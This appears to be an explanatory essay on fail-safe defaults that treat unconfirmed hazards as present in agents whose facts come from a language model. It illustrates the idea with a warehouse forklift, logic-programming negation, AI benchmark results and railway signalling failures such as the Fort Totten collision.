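# Fail-safe defaults that treat unconfirmed hazards as present

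## Agents that reason from facts supplied by a language model

Some autonomous machines use a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, to turn incoming text and pictures into short formal statements. A second program, made of explicit rules, uses those statements to choose an action. This design is attractive because people can read the rules and can sometimes prove how a program built from them will behave, which is far harder with a large language model. However, the rules respond only to hazards included in the statements, so if the model omits one, the machine acts as though that hazard did not exist.

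A device is fail-safe if losing power or a signal leaves it in a safe state. For example, a lift's brakes clamp shut when the power fails. A fail-safe default applies the same principle to missing facts. The idea draws on logic programming, safety engineering, the verification of software agents and recent tests of language models, but no single work appears to cover all of it.

### From a shift report to a decision

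A driverless forklift in a warehouse is about to enter aisle 3 to fetch a pallet. It first reads the outgoing supervisor's typed shift report and text descriptions of what the cameras show. Its rules have a symbol for each of three conditions that would make entry dangerous: `person_near(aisle3)`, `spill(aisle3)` and `unstable_load(aisle3)`. These are predicates, statements about a thing or a place that are either true or false. They are hazard predicates because if any one of them is true, some action is dangerous (here, driving in).

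The translator is the language model that produces these facts, and the symbolic core is the rule-based part that chooses the action. Programmers often build the core as a BDI agent, which they write in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. In this technical sense, beliefs are entries in the agent's store of facts, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has adopted and is carrying out. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, defines beliefs with the warning that this information is "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect".

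In the agent language that they use, a plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is the event that calls for the plan, usually a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists conditions on the agent's beliefs that must hold before the plan can run, and the body lists the steps. Put in the same terms, the forklift's plan might look like this:

```
trigger:  new goal fetch_pallet(aisle3)
guard:    no belief person_near(aisle3)
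          no belief spill(aisle3)
          no belief unstable_load(aisle3)
body:     enter(aisle3), lift pallet, reverse out
```

A second plan covers the remaining cases. If the agent holds any of the three beliefs, the forklift waits at the entrance to the aisle and calls a supervisor.

Suppose the shift report contains the line "hydraulic oil on the floor halfway down aisle 3, cleaner called". The translator outputs `spill(aisle3)`. The core adds that fact to its beliefs, so the guard on the first plan fails. The second plan then applies, and the forklift waits.

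The arrangement does not depend on language models. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes it for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. Software processes the raw sensor data, and the agent interprets the result as logical statements and picks among plans that engineers wrote in advance. If these statements place an obstacle on the way to waypoint B, the rover heads for waypoint C. The architecture confines machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying images. The reason, given in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), is that a symbolic component should make the executive decisions so that engineers can verify them.

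*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) is the closest precedent for separating the translator from the core. In its design, several "evidential reasoners" turn information about the situation into logical form, and an "ethical arbiter" reasons over the results. Dennis and Fisher observed that the case studies for earlier systems either gathered evidence in very simple ways or relied on an oracle to supply the facts, as a language model now does.

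### What model checking proved

Model checking works through every state that a program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property, whereas a test runs the program on only some inputs. The AJPF model checker for BDI agents runs on the agent's actual code. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that this removes the need for a separate model of the program, so the results apply to the real system.

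Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied the technique to an agent that ranks its plans by an ethical policy. They proved that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". This means it never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one.

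In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis and colleagues assume that the ordinary plans of an agent controlling an unmanned aircraft are ethical. When those plans run out or stop working, the agent asks an outside planner for new ones, and the planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it risks violating. Each concern has a rank, with higher ranks for graver violations. The agent prefers the plan whose gravest violation ranks lowest and, if plans tie, the one with the fewest violations of that rank.

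In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on a runway, and the agent turns left. A left turn risks damage to the aircraft (rank 1) and to the runway lights (rank 2). A right turn risks damage to the aircraft and a collision with a member of the airport staff who has strayed onto the manoeuvring area (rank 3). Carrying straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft (rank 4).

The verification itself used a different scenario, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or vanish at any point. One of the four properties that the checker confirmed was

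$$\Box\,\bigl(B\,\mathit{concern}(\varphi_3) \rightarrow B\,\mathit{others\_violate}([\varphi_3,\varphi_4])\bigr)$$

where □ means "always", *B* means "the agent believes", φ₃ is the concern not to hit objects on the ground and φ₄ the graver concern not to hit another aircraft. In words: whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates φ₃, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates φ₃ or φ₄. Each property took between 21 and 25 seconds to verify, over 54 states. The authors call this work preliminary and leave open how well it scales. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a further check, on an emergency landing. The checker went through every combination of four possible landing plans and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on a public road only when no empty field is available.

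Every claim in the formula is about what the agent believes (*B*), and none is about where the other aircraft actually is. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) says that the 2016 agent relies on "external entities" to identify which of its actions impinge on which principles. In the earlier prototype, those entities were hard-coded stand-ins for a planner. The labels were right because the researchers wrote them, customising the stand-ins to each scenario.

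A single wrong label can lead the agent to choose a dangerous plan. If the planner fails to label the right turn with the risk to the member of staff, the right turn violates only one concern of rank 1, while the left turn violates concerns of ranks 1 and 2. The same ordering then sends the aircraft right, towards the person. Every verified property still holds, because the agent has chosen the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs.

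An exhaustive search does not help either. In another study that Dennis and Fisher recount in their 2024 paper, the checker received every possible combination of labels on a robot's candidate tasks. Most of those combinations would be false in any particular situation. The checker confirmed that the robot's choice fitted the labels in every case, but it did not check whether the labels were true. Dennis and Fisher are open about this, and in 2018 they counted it as an advantage of their architecture that engineers could verify the ethical reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidential reasoners. That seems fair, provided somebody also verifies that accuracy.

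### The colleague in aisle 3

The next morning's shift report includes the sentence "Sam is restocking the low shelves in aisle 3 until seven." The translator converts the rest of the report into correct facts about pallets and battery levels, but outputs nothing for that sentence, which is phrased as staffing news and mentions no danger. The racking hides Sam from the cameras, so the camera descriptions contain only shelves and boxes. The core finds no belief `person_near(aisle3)` and no belief in a spill or an unstable load, so the guard is satisfied and the forklift drives in.

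The core has applied its rules correctly, and a model checker would pass the program both before and after the accident. The fault is in the guard, which treats the lack of a belief in a hazard as evidence that there is no hazard. This is ordinary programming practice. For example, the aircraft code of Dennis and colleagues contains a rule by which all is well if the agent has no belief that the brakes have failed. The rule relies on the closed-world assumption, that whatever is not stated or derivable is false. This assumption may be reasonable when the agent polls the vehicle's own sensors for brake failure, but it is much less reasonable when the only source is prose that one person wrote for another.

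*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that removing the split and letting the language model plan the route would help, even though the model received the sentence about Sam. The paper's benchmark, DESPITE, appeared in April 2026 and contains 12,279 robot planning tasks. The tasks draw on collections of household tasks, a database of social norms, and injury records from US emergency departments. Human reviewers looked at every task that passed the automatic checks.

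In the leading example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The action `PLACE_ON(knife, table)` is dangerous only when `child_near(table)` holds, so `child_near(table)` is a hazard predicate in the same sense as in the forklift example. The model is given the predicate in its description of the starting state, but must infer from context which actions are dangerous under which conditions. It then writes a plan, which a validator executes symbolically, starting a danger counter at zero and raising it whenever a dangerous action takes place while its condition holds. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero, for example by putting the knife in a drawer and closing it.

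The main experiment tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of them but produced a dangerous plan for 28% to 29%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best safety record, but nearly one in five of its valid plans still triggered a danger, compared with more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Larger models improved far more at planning than at avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 open-source models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the share of tasks with a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not the robot could have carried them out, ranged only from 38% to 57%. The product of the two rates almost perfectly predicts the share of tasks that a model completes safely (R² = 0.99). The larger open-source models therefore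 look safer mostly because more of their plans work.

Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks lowered danger avoidance by an average of 10.9 percentage points across seven models. This suggests that a model could miss one sentence about Sam in a shift report full of details about pallets and battery levels.

The researchers queried the proprietary models in November 2025 and chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the pattern in the results deserves more weight than the levels. That pattern favours keeping a symbolic core, because an explicit rule against leaving a knife on a table when `child_near(table)` holds would have applied every time.

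The benchmark does not test for omitted hazards, because every model receives the hazard predicate ready-made. The validator depends on that predicate as heavily as the forklift does. If `child_near(table)` is missing from the starting state, the danger condition never holds, the counter stays at zero, and the validator passes the knife on the table as safe. Moving the decision into rules helps when a model has the fact but fails to use it, not when the fact is missing.

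### Omission, false denial and invention

In an omission, as with Sam, the translator outputs nothing about a person in aisle 3. A translator can also get a hazard wrong by outputting something false. In a false denial, it outputs an explicit statement that nobody is there, although somebody is. In an invention, it outputs a fact with no basis in the text or images, such as `spill(aisle3)` when no source mentions a spill and the floor is dry.

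Under the forklift's present plan, an omission and a false denial both end with the forklift in the aisle, but they need different fixes. The core can find omissions mechanically by going down its list of hazards and checking which ones have no answer. A false denial supplies a wrong answer, so no check for missing answers will catch it, and protection has to come from being strict about what counts as evidence of absence. An invented hazard usually causes a needless stop, but an invented reassurance, such as a barrier across the aisle that nobody put up, could do as much damage as a false denial.

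Under the proposed default, the core treats every hazard on its list as present until evidence covering the right place and time rules it out.

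## Absent, false and unknown: what an unstated fact means

When the translator outputs nothing about whether a person is in aisle 3, the core can treat the person as absent or treat their presence as unknown. Logic and database researchers named these two policies decades ago, and the hazard default is easiest to state in their terms.

### Closed, open and locally closed worlds

The forklift's guard relies on the closed-world assumption, which is that any statement missing from the record is false. People read a railway timetable this way when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, whether a missing statement is true is unknown. For example, a postcard that doesn't mention rain doesn't show that the week was dry. The local closed-world assumption treats missing statements as false only for predicates for which somebody has declared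 the source complete, and leaves the rest unknown.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a software release. A record shows that a service has passed its unit tests, but contains nothing about approval. A rule allows a service to go live if it has passed the tests and has approval. If the record is complete for approvals, the service has not been approved. If the record is incomplete, the service may or may not have been approved. The visible facts are the same in both cases, and only the policy for interpreting missing information differs. *ClosureBench* calls this policy the closure contract.

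A warehouse needs the local version, because some of its records are complete and others are not. The stock database may well list every pallet, in which case a pallet missing from it is not in the building. The shift report does not list everyone present, because the supervisor writes down only what seems worth passing on. The forklift's original guard treated the report as complete for people, spills and loads.

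### Two kinds of "not"

In a logic program, choosing between these policies means choosing between two kinds of negation. Weak negation, or negation as failure, is written `not p` and holds whenever the program cannot derive p. Strong negation, written `-p` or `¬p`, states explicitly that p is false and holds only if the program derives it or receives it as a fact, as with p itself.

Early logic programs had only weak negation. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added strong negation, which it called "classical", because traditional logic programming had no direct way to handle incomplete information. A program with both kinds can answer a question about p with yes if it has derived p, no if it has derived ¬p, and unknown if it has derived neither. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler,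 2024) traces how this changed the meaning of a missing p from "p is false" in the older programs to "nothing is known about p" in the newer ones, provided ¬p is missing too.

The standard illustration is a railway crossing. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, in *Answer Set Programming*, a primer on a form of logic programming that uses both negations, credit it to the AI pioneer John McCarthy. An agent should cross the rails if no train is approaching, and a programmer could write that instruction in two ways. Slightly simplified, they are:

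```
walk :- at_crossing(L), not train_approaches(L).
walk :- at_crossing(L), -train_approaches(L).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `L` stands for any location. Under the first rule, the agent walks when it has no evidence of a train, even if it has not looked. Under the second, it walks only when it can show that no train is coming. Eiter and his co-authors prefer the second rule here, because a train the agent has not yet perceived could kill it.

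Bus drivers follow the stricter rule at railway crossings. In the US state of Georgia, Georgia DDS's *10.4 Railroad-highway Crossings* tells them not to cross unless they can see far enough to "know for certain that no trains are approaching". It also tells them to plan routes with the longest possible view of the track at crossings, which is sensible because they need to see enough of the track to confirm that no train is coming.

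Applied to the forklift, the two kinds of guard differ in only one case, which is Sam's:

| What the core has about a person in aisle 3 | Guard with weak negation | Guard with strong negation |
|---|---|---|
| A report that somebody is there | Wait | Wait |
| Nothing | Enter | Wait |
| A statement that nobody is there | Enter | Enter |

Strong negation protects only as well as the source of its negative facts. Suppose a programmer writes the strict crossing rule and elsewhere adds this line:

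```
-train_approaches(L) :- not train_approaches(L).
```

This rule is the closed-world assumption for a single predicate, in the form Gelfond and Lifschitz gave it. Lierler quotes them as saying that once a program contains such a rule, the two negations become interchangeable in the conditions of its other rules. The strict crossing rule then permits everything the lax one does. A translator can cause the same failure without such a rule if it outputs `-person_near(aisle3)` whenever the text does not mention a person.

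Among languages for BDI agents, Jason has both weak negation (`not`) and strong negation (`~`). Gwendolen, designed with model checking in mind, also uses `~`, but in a guard it means only that the agent lacks the belief. A reviewer who knows Jason could easily mistake a lax Gwendolen guard for a strict one. A Gwendolen programmer who wants the strict version can add a second predicate, such as `clear_of_people(aisle3)`, and a check that the core never holds it together with `person_near(aisle3)`. This works as well as built-in strong negation, which Eiter and colleagues define by the same translation, with a new predicate for each negative statement and a constraint that forbids contradictions.

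### The default as a rule

The hazard default takes one line:

```
hazard(H) :- not ruled_out(H).
```

Under this rule, hazard H counts as present if the core cannot derive that H has been ruled out. The negation is weak, as it was at the railway crossing, where it was dangerous because a lack of evidence about trains let the agent go. Here it applies to a different predicate, whether the hazard has been cleared, so the forklift is held back when evidence of clearance is missing.

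The one-line rule is in fact the closed-world assumption again, this time for clearances. Written out in two steps, it becomes:

```
-ruled_out(H) :- not ruled_out(H).
hazard(H)     :- -ruled_out(H).
```

The first line treats any clearance the core does not have as nonexistent. The second treats any hazard without a clearance as present. The first line makes the two negations interchangeable for `ruled_out`, so the pair reduces to the single rule above. The forklift's old guard made the same assumption about hazards, as if the program contained `-person_near(A) :- not person_near(A)`. The new design keeps the closed-world assumption but applies it to clearances instead of hazards.

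A missing approval can safely count as "no" because an approval permits an action. If none is recorded for a software release, treating the gap as "false" or "unknown" makes little difference to safety, since the service stays offline either way and the worst result is an unnecessary question to whoever signs approvals. The choice does matter for a forklift when no person is recorded in an aisle, because a person's presence forbids driving in. If Sam is in the aisle but unrecorded, treating the gap as "false" sends the forklift in, while treating it as "unknown" keeps the forklift out.

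A working version needs a little more than one line:

```
hazard(H) :- listed(H), not ruled_out(H).
hazard(H) :- listed(H), reported(H).
```

The condition `listed(H)` limits the rule to hazards that engineers have written down, and leaving it out can cause an accident. Suppose the core runs the one-line version in Prolog, a logic programming language, and queries for any hazard, with `H` unfilled. Prolog evaluates `not ruled_out(H)` by looking for anything that has a clearance. If it finds one, for example for the spill, the condition fails and the query returns no hazards. One correct clearance for a dry floor would then cancel the presumption about people. With `listed(H)` in front, Prolog first fills in a particular hazard and then looks for that hazard's clearance. Eiter and colleagues write the textbook default that a bird flies unless known not to in the same form, `flies(X) :- bird(X),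 not -flies(X)`, where `bird(X)` limits the rule to birds.

The second line lets a report of a hazard override a clearance. Without it, a detector that wrongly cleared the aisle would cancel a correct report that Sam was there. With plain strong negation, a program that derives both p and ¬p has no answer set, so it has no consistent set of conclusions to act on. Here `reported(H)` and `ruled_out(H)` can both hold, and the hazard then counts as present.

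The forklift's guard now requires that no hazard on the list for aisle 3 count as present. On Sam's morning, suppose a floor scanner has cleared the spill and a rack sensor has cleared the load. The translator outputs nothing about Sam, just as before. The core goes down its list:

- `spill(aisle3)` has a clearance and no report, so neither rule applies.
- `unstable_load(aisle3)` has a clearance and no report either.
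- `person_near(aisle3)` has no clearance, so the core derives `hazard(person_near(aisle3))`.

The guard fails, so the forklift waits at the entrance and calls a supervisor. At seven, Sam leaves. The supervisor walks the aisle, shuts the gate at the far end and enters a clearance. The core can no longer derive the hazard, so the forklift drives in. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic because a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion.

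The translator can still omit Sam, but the omission now makes the forklift wait. The forklift enters an occupied aisle only if the core holds a false clearance and no report of the person. Safety therefore depends heavily on the evidence behind `ruled_out`, and the rule does not make that evidence reliable.

A strong-negation guard would also have stopped the forklift, but the extra predicate lets programmers write the default once instead of choosing the right negation in every guard of every plan. It also gives the core an explicit fact to show the supervisor, along with the reason for it: no clearance for people in aisle 3.

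### Permission rather than exclusion

Computer security reached the same design half a century ago. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it has been explicitly permitted. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, had already listed the principle among five lessons from building Multics, an operating system that many people used at once from separate terminals. Each file had a list of who could use it, and the system refused anyone whose name did not match an entry.

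Saltzer gave two reasons for refusing access by default. Designers of a large system will overlook some of its objects, and refusal is the safer default for those. Mistakes are also easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that works by granting permission tends to refuse somebody who should have access, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in one that works by exclusion tends to let somebody in, and the failure "may go unnoticed".

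The second reason applies to the warehouse almost unchanged. If the floor scanner stops sending clearances, forklifts queue at the aisles and someone soon investigates. Under the old guard, if a translator never reports people whom the text describes as restocking shelves, the forklift drives in anyway. On most mornings it encounters nobody, so the log shows a long run of successful trips and the fault stays hidden until someone is in the forklift's path.

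The first reason applies only in part. Multics refused anyone it had no grounds to admit, including people its designers had never imagined. The forklift treats only the hazards on its list as present by default. If nobody thought of a leaking gas cylinder, the core has no predicate for one, requires no clearance and lets the forklift drive in. The default works by permission for each listed hazard, but the list itself works by exclusion, because it names the conditions that would keep the forklift out. Applying Saltzer's principle fully would mean describing the conditions that make an aisle fit to enter, such as being gated, swept and within a set temperature range, and refusing entry in all other cases. Some industrial sites could do that, but it is much harder to imagine for a robot in a family kitchen.

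Multics itself departed from the principle. An administrator could give everyone on a project access to a file and then bar one member by name. Saltzer acknowledges in a footnote that this is selective exclusion, which risks undetected errors, but explains that the alternative, listing every other member, was clumsy. Warehouse managers will also be tempted to depart from the principle when clearances are slow to arrive.

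### When presence triggers an action

So far, presuming a hazard has only stopped the forklift from doing something, but this will not be true of every predicate that sounds like a hazard.

A building's control agent might have a plan, triggered by `person_trapped(server_room)`, that opens the server room door after the fire system has flooded the room with carbon dioxide. The gas puts out flames but also suffocates people, and opening the door releases it into the corridor, where other staff may be standing. If the agent presumes somebody is trapped until evidence rules it out, it will open the door after every discharge for which it has no such evidence, even if the room is empty. Neither this nor presuming the room empty is cautious, because opening the door can kill people in the corridor and keeping it shut can kill anyone trapped inside.

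Before the discharge, the same agent has to decide whether to flood the room at all. A person inside is a reason not to, so presuming somebody is present is cautious in the ordinary way about the gas, though not necessarily about the fire. The agent should therefore presume that somebody is present when making this decision, but needs real evidence of it for the other. This means the default has to be tied to a predicate together with the action it bears on.

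Engineers can check for this by searching the agent's plans for every place where a listed hazard appears. If a guard requires the hazard to be absent, presuming it present can only rule out that plan. If the hazard appears in a trigger, or in a guard that requires it to be present, presuming it present makes an action available, and someone has to decide whether that action is harmless when the presumption is wrong. The forklift's waiting plan is an example, because a presumed person is enough to trigger it. The plan is acceptable because waiting at the mouth of an aisle rarely hurts anyone, though stopping can be harmful in other places.

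The server room fails the check, but the predicates already in use are enough to fix it. The plan that opens the door should depend on `reported(person_trapped(server_room))`, which needs positive evidence, instead of `hazard(person_trapped(server_room))`, which the default can make true without any. A trapped person would then get no automatic rescue if the translator failed to report them. To reduce that risk, a third plan can sound an alarm and send somebody with breathing apparatus to look when the core has neither a report nor a clearance. The default should therefore treat a listed hazard as present only for withholding an action, and only until evidence rules the hazard out.

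### In the prompt or in the code

A developer could try to get the same effect without changing the core by instructing the translator in its prompt to treat an unmentioned person as present. This depends on whether language models apply a stated policy about unstated facts, which Belardinelli and colleagues built ClosureBench to test.

The 320 small scenarios cover eight domains, including hospital access and robotics operations. Each gives the model some facts, a few rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. Every scenario has an open-world, a closed-world and a locally closed version, which makes 960 instances. The prompt states which of these policies applies and names any complete predicates, so the model does not have to guess. In 192 scenarios, the right answer can depend on the policy. The other 128 are controls, where the facts determine the answer under any policy.

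The six models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, and each went through the whole set three times. Overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%, but this overstates their ability, because a fixed strategy that reads every gap the same way, whatever the prompt states, scores 70%. Core switch accuracy is more informative. It is the share of the 192 scenarios for which a model gets all three versions right. The fixed strategy scores zero on this measure, and the models ranged from 18.23% to 99.31%.

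The scores combine two errors that have very different consequences for a machine near people. A model can answer "unknown" when the predicate is complete and a missing fact means "false", or answer "false" when the predicate is incomplete and nobody knows.

| Model | Core switch accuracy | Wrong answers where the predicate was complete | Needless requests for information | Gaps in an incomplete source treated as closed |
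|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.31% | 0.35% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 78.47% | 43.05% | 23.38% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.43% | 37.85% | 21.76% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.75% | 50.35% | 21.07% | 29.70% |
| Mistral Small | 27.60% | 68.40% | 39.00% | 8.48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.23% | 95.49% | 45.60% | 2.73% |

The much more common error was to leave complete predicates open, treating an unstated fact as unknown rather than false. When Belardinelli and colleagues had the models choose whether to approve, deny or request information, this error led to needless questions. Three otherwise capable models asked for more information in over a fifth of the cases where the record already justified a refusal. In a warehouse, a model making this error would waste a supervisor's time, for instance by querying a gate log that already accounts for everyone.

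The forklift enters the aisle where Sam is if the model closes an incomplete predicate, treating a fact as false because an incomplete source doesn't state it. In the basic test, four of the six models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, never made this error under the local policy. A further test divided the evidence between a source that was complete for certain predicates and another that was only partial. In that test, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated facts missing from incomplete sources as false in 29.70% of the relevant cases. A forklift that uses a shift report, camera descriptions and a gate log is in much the same position, so a clean score on the basic test is weak reassurance.

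The results don't measure error rates in real warehouses. The researchers generated the text from templates without paraphrasing it, and they tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that a prompt can convey the policy, at least with text this tidy. Sampling settings can also matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro's core switch accuracy fell from 77.43% to 61.11% when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's word choice more random.

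The benchmark's correct answers come from a short program, which is a good argument for using code to apply the policy. The program applies the rules until they yield nothing new, looks for the statement among the results, then looks for an explicit denial, and applies the stated policy only if it finds neither. Given the facts, it never makes either of the two errors in the table. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test a design in which a language model supplies the facts and a program applies the policy. Still, there seems to be little reason to use a language model for this last step when a few lines of code do it exactly and a model checker can examine them.

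Putting the default in the prompt would also destroy information. A translator that reports a person whenever the text doesn't rule one out would give the core the same `person_near(aisle3)` for a sentence about Sam as for a report that never mentions people. The supervisor could not tell a sighting from a presumption. The core needs that distinction in the server room, where the door opens if a person is reported but must not open if one is only presumed.

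The default therefore belongs in the core's code. The prompt only needs to make the translator mark each hazard as reported, denied or not covered by its sources. If the translator omits a hazard, the core finds no clearance for it and the forklift waits.

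## What it takes to rule a hazard out

The forklift now stays out of aisle 3 until the core can derive `ruled_out(person_near(aisle3))`. If any message that the aisle is clear were enough to derive it, the forklift could still enter at five because of a note somebody wrote at noon.

### Four conditions

Evidence rules a hazard out only if it covers the whole area where the hazard would matter, is recent enough, comes from a source able to detect the hazard, and states that the hazard is absent. As a rule for the core:

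```
ruled_out(H) :- denied(H, Source, Area, Time),
                covers(Area, H),
                fresh(Time, H),
                able(Source, H).
```

Here `denied` records a source's explicit statement that the hazard was absent from an area at a certain time. Any one of the four lines can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose a camera at the mouth of the aisle correctly reports nobody in view, but the racking hides the corner at the far end where the pallet is. The camera's view doesn't include all of the area the forklift will drive through, so `covers` fails.

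A second camera can see the corner, but its latest image is two minutes old. A person walking at a normal pace of about 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 170 metres in that time, so `fresh` fails. The time limit depends on the hazard. A stack of boxes that was stable two minutes ago is probably still stable if nobody has touched it. For people, a closed gate works better than any time limit because it keeps an old observation true, which is why the supervisor in the earlier example shut the far gate before entering a clearance. Without a gate, the clearance has to be renewed for as long as the forklift is in the aisle. If the renewals stop, the clearance lapses without anybody cancelling it, and the hazard counts as present again.

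Suppose the lights fail at night and the camera keeps sending black images. The person detector finds nobody in them and outputs "no person". This output is explicit, current and about the right place, but the camera could not have shown anyone in the dark, so `able` fails. One test is to fix a marker to the far wall and accept "no person" only while the detector can find the marker.

The shift report does not rule the hazard out because it contains no sentence about people in aisle 3. The translator therefore marks the hazard as not covered, and the core has no `denied` fact.

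### A current that means "clear"

Railway engineers faced the same problem when they had to decide whether a stretch of track, called a block, was empty. A circuit that lit a lamp whenever a train arrived would have been dangerous, because a broken wire would have looked like an empty track. The track circuit works the other way round. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the type on Washington's Metrorail:

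1. A transmitter at one end of the block feeds a coded electrical signal into the rails.
2. If the block is empty, the signal travels along the rails to a receiver at the other end.
3. Electronics check the strength and coding of what arrives. If both are right, they energise the coil of a relay, which lifts a metal arm. A raised arm means the block is vacant.
4. When a train enters, its wheels and axles join the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The coil loses power, the arm drops, and the block counts as occupied.

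The arm also drops if the power fails or a broken rail interrupts the signal. The equipment cannot distinguish these faults from a train, but it responds safely to all of them by holding the next train back.

US federal rules require this of most railways. *Part 236* (eCFR) requires the track relay to be without power when a train occupies any part of the circuit or a rail is broken or missing. A companion rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 1996) requires a signal to show its most restrictive indication if the track relay or the signal's control circuit loses power.

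The track circuit meets all four conditions. The signal has to cross the whole block, it arrives continuously, a train interrupts it, and its arrival is a positive indication that the block is vacant. Detection is its weakest point. Part 236 makes an exception for a circuit that misses a train because rust, sand or dirt keeps the wheels from making good contact with the rails, but it requires a railway that knows of such conditions to take other precautions.

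### Live until tested dead

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, similarly requires ungrounded terminals at high-voltage test facilities to be "treated as energized until tests demonstrate that they are deenergized".

Ordinary electrical work follows a similar sequence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) starts from the rule that live parts should be disconnected before anybody works on or near them. Under the same regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, a qualified person must still confirm that the switched-off equipment cannot restart, by trying the controls or in some other way. That person then tests the parts workers will be exposed to and checks them for voltage from other sources, such as a neighbouring cable. If the circuit is above 600 volts, the tester must be checked immediately before and after the test.

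The tester is checked before and after use because a broken tester and a dead circuit give the same reading. The first check shows that the tester can detect a voltage, and the second shows that it has not failed since. The marker on the warehouse wall provides the same check on the camera, provided the detector finds the marker both before and after looking for people.

A test showing that a circuit is dead is reliable only while nobody can reconnect the supply. Southern Utah University's *Working On or Near Energized Circuits* therefore tells staff to treat disconnected parts as energised unless they have been properly locked out or tagged.

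### Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station in Washington, killing nine people. The track circuit was reporting the stationary train's block as vacant.

The trouble began five days earlier, when a crew replaced the device that fed the signal into the rails of that block. To make the relay rise with the track empty, the crew had to increase the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At the new setting, an amplifier produced stray pulses, which travelled to the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The transmitter's signal drove these pulses, so they had the right coding, and they were strong enough for the receiver to accept. The relay therefore stayed up even when a train diverted the real signal.

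The circuit failed to detect almost every train for five days. At first there was no collision, because an undetected train received no speed command, which its equipment treated as a command to stop. The train slowed, coasted into the next block, where the system detected it again, and carried on. On the 22nd, train 214 entered the faulty block in heavy traffic at only about 25 miles per hour and stopped entirely inside it. The train behind it had also stopped, but after about 39 seconds the system commanded it to proceed at 55 miles per hour. Its operator applied the emergency brake when the stationary train came into view, but it was too late to stop.

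The signalling followed the closed-loop principle, which the NTSB defines as verifying every condition for a permission before granting it and while it lasts. The check ran continuously and gave a positive result, but something other than an empty track could also produce that result. Designers therefore have to ask what besides the absence of the hazard could produce a clearance. For the forklift, an obvious candidate is the translator, a language model that may write "no person in aisle 3" merely because such reports often include that line.

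The routine test missed the fault. Technicians simulated a train by laying a low-resistance wire, called a shunt, across the rails ten feet from the transmitter. After the accident, investigators found that the faulty circuit still detected a shunt there, but detected one only intermittently at the receiver end and never in the middle. The technicians who ran the quarterly test on the first day of the fault concluded that the circuit was safe. Metrorail had ordered an additional test in the middle of each circuit after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Similarly, a forklift camera that passes a test with somebody standing at the mouth of the aisle could miss somebody crouching halfway down.

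The control centre's software also raised roughly 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, classed them as minor and deleted them automatically if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger. The program that set train speeds did not use past data, so it did not detect that a train had entered a block and never come out. After the 2005 incidents, Metrorail engineers had written a tool to find such disappearances in the records and recommended running it monthly, but a Metrorail manager told the inquiry that he could find no documentation of those runs.

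### When a restriction should end

If a camera reported aisle 3 empty after Sam had gone in and nobody had seen him leave, a core with a memory of earlier events would have grounds to treat the report as unreliable. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues for keeping this kind of memory in homes. It proposes that if the evidence for lifting a restriction is missing or out of date, the restriction should stay active while the robot checks again or asks somebody.

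In one example, a robot wipes up spilled washable paint with a dark cloth, and an interruption stops it halfway through rinsing the cloth. Later, somebody asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot cannot tell by looking whether any paint is left. A "cleaned" entry in its task record would not be enough to rule that out. The robot should finish washing the cloth and check it, or fetch one that it knows to be clean.

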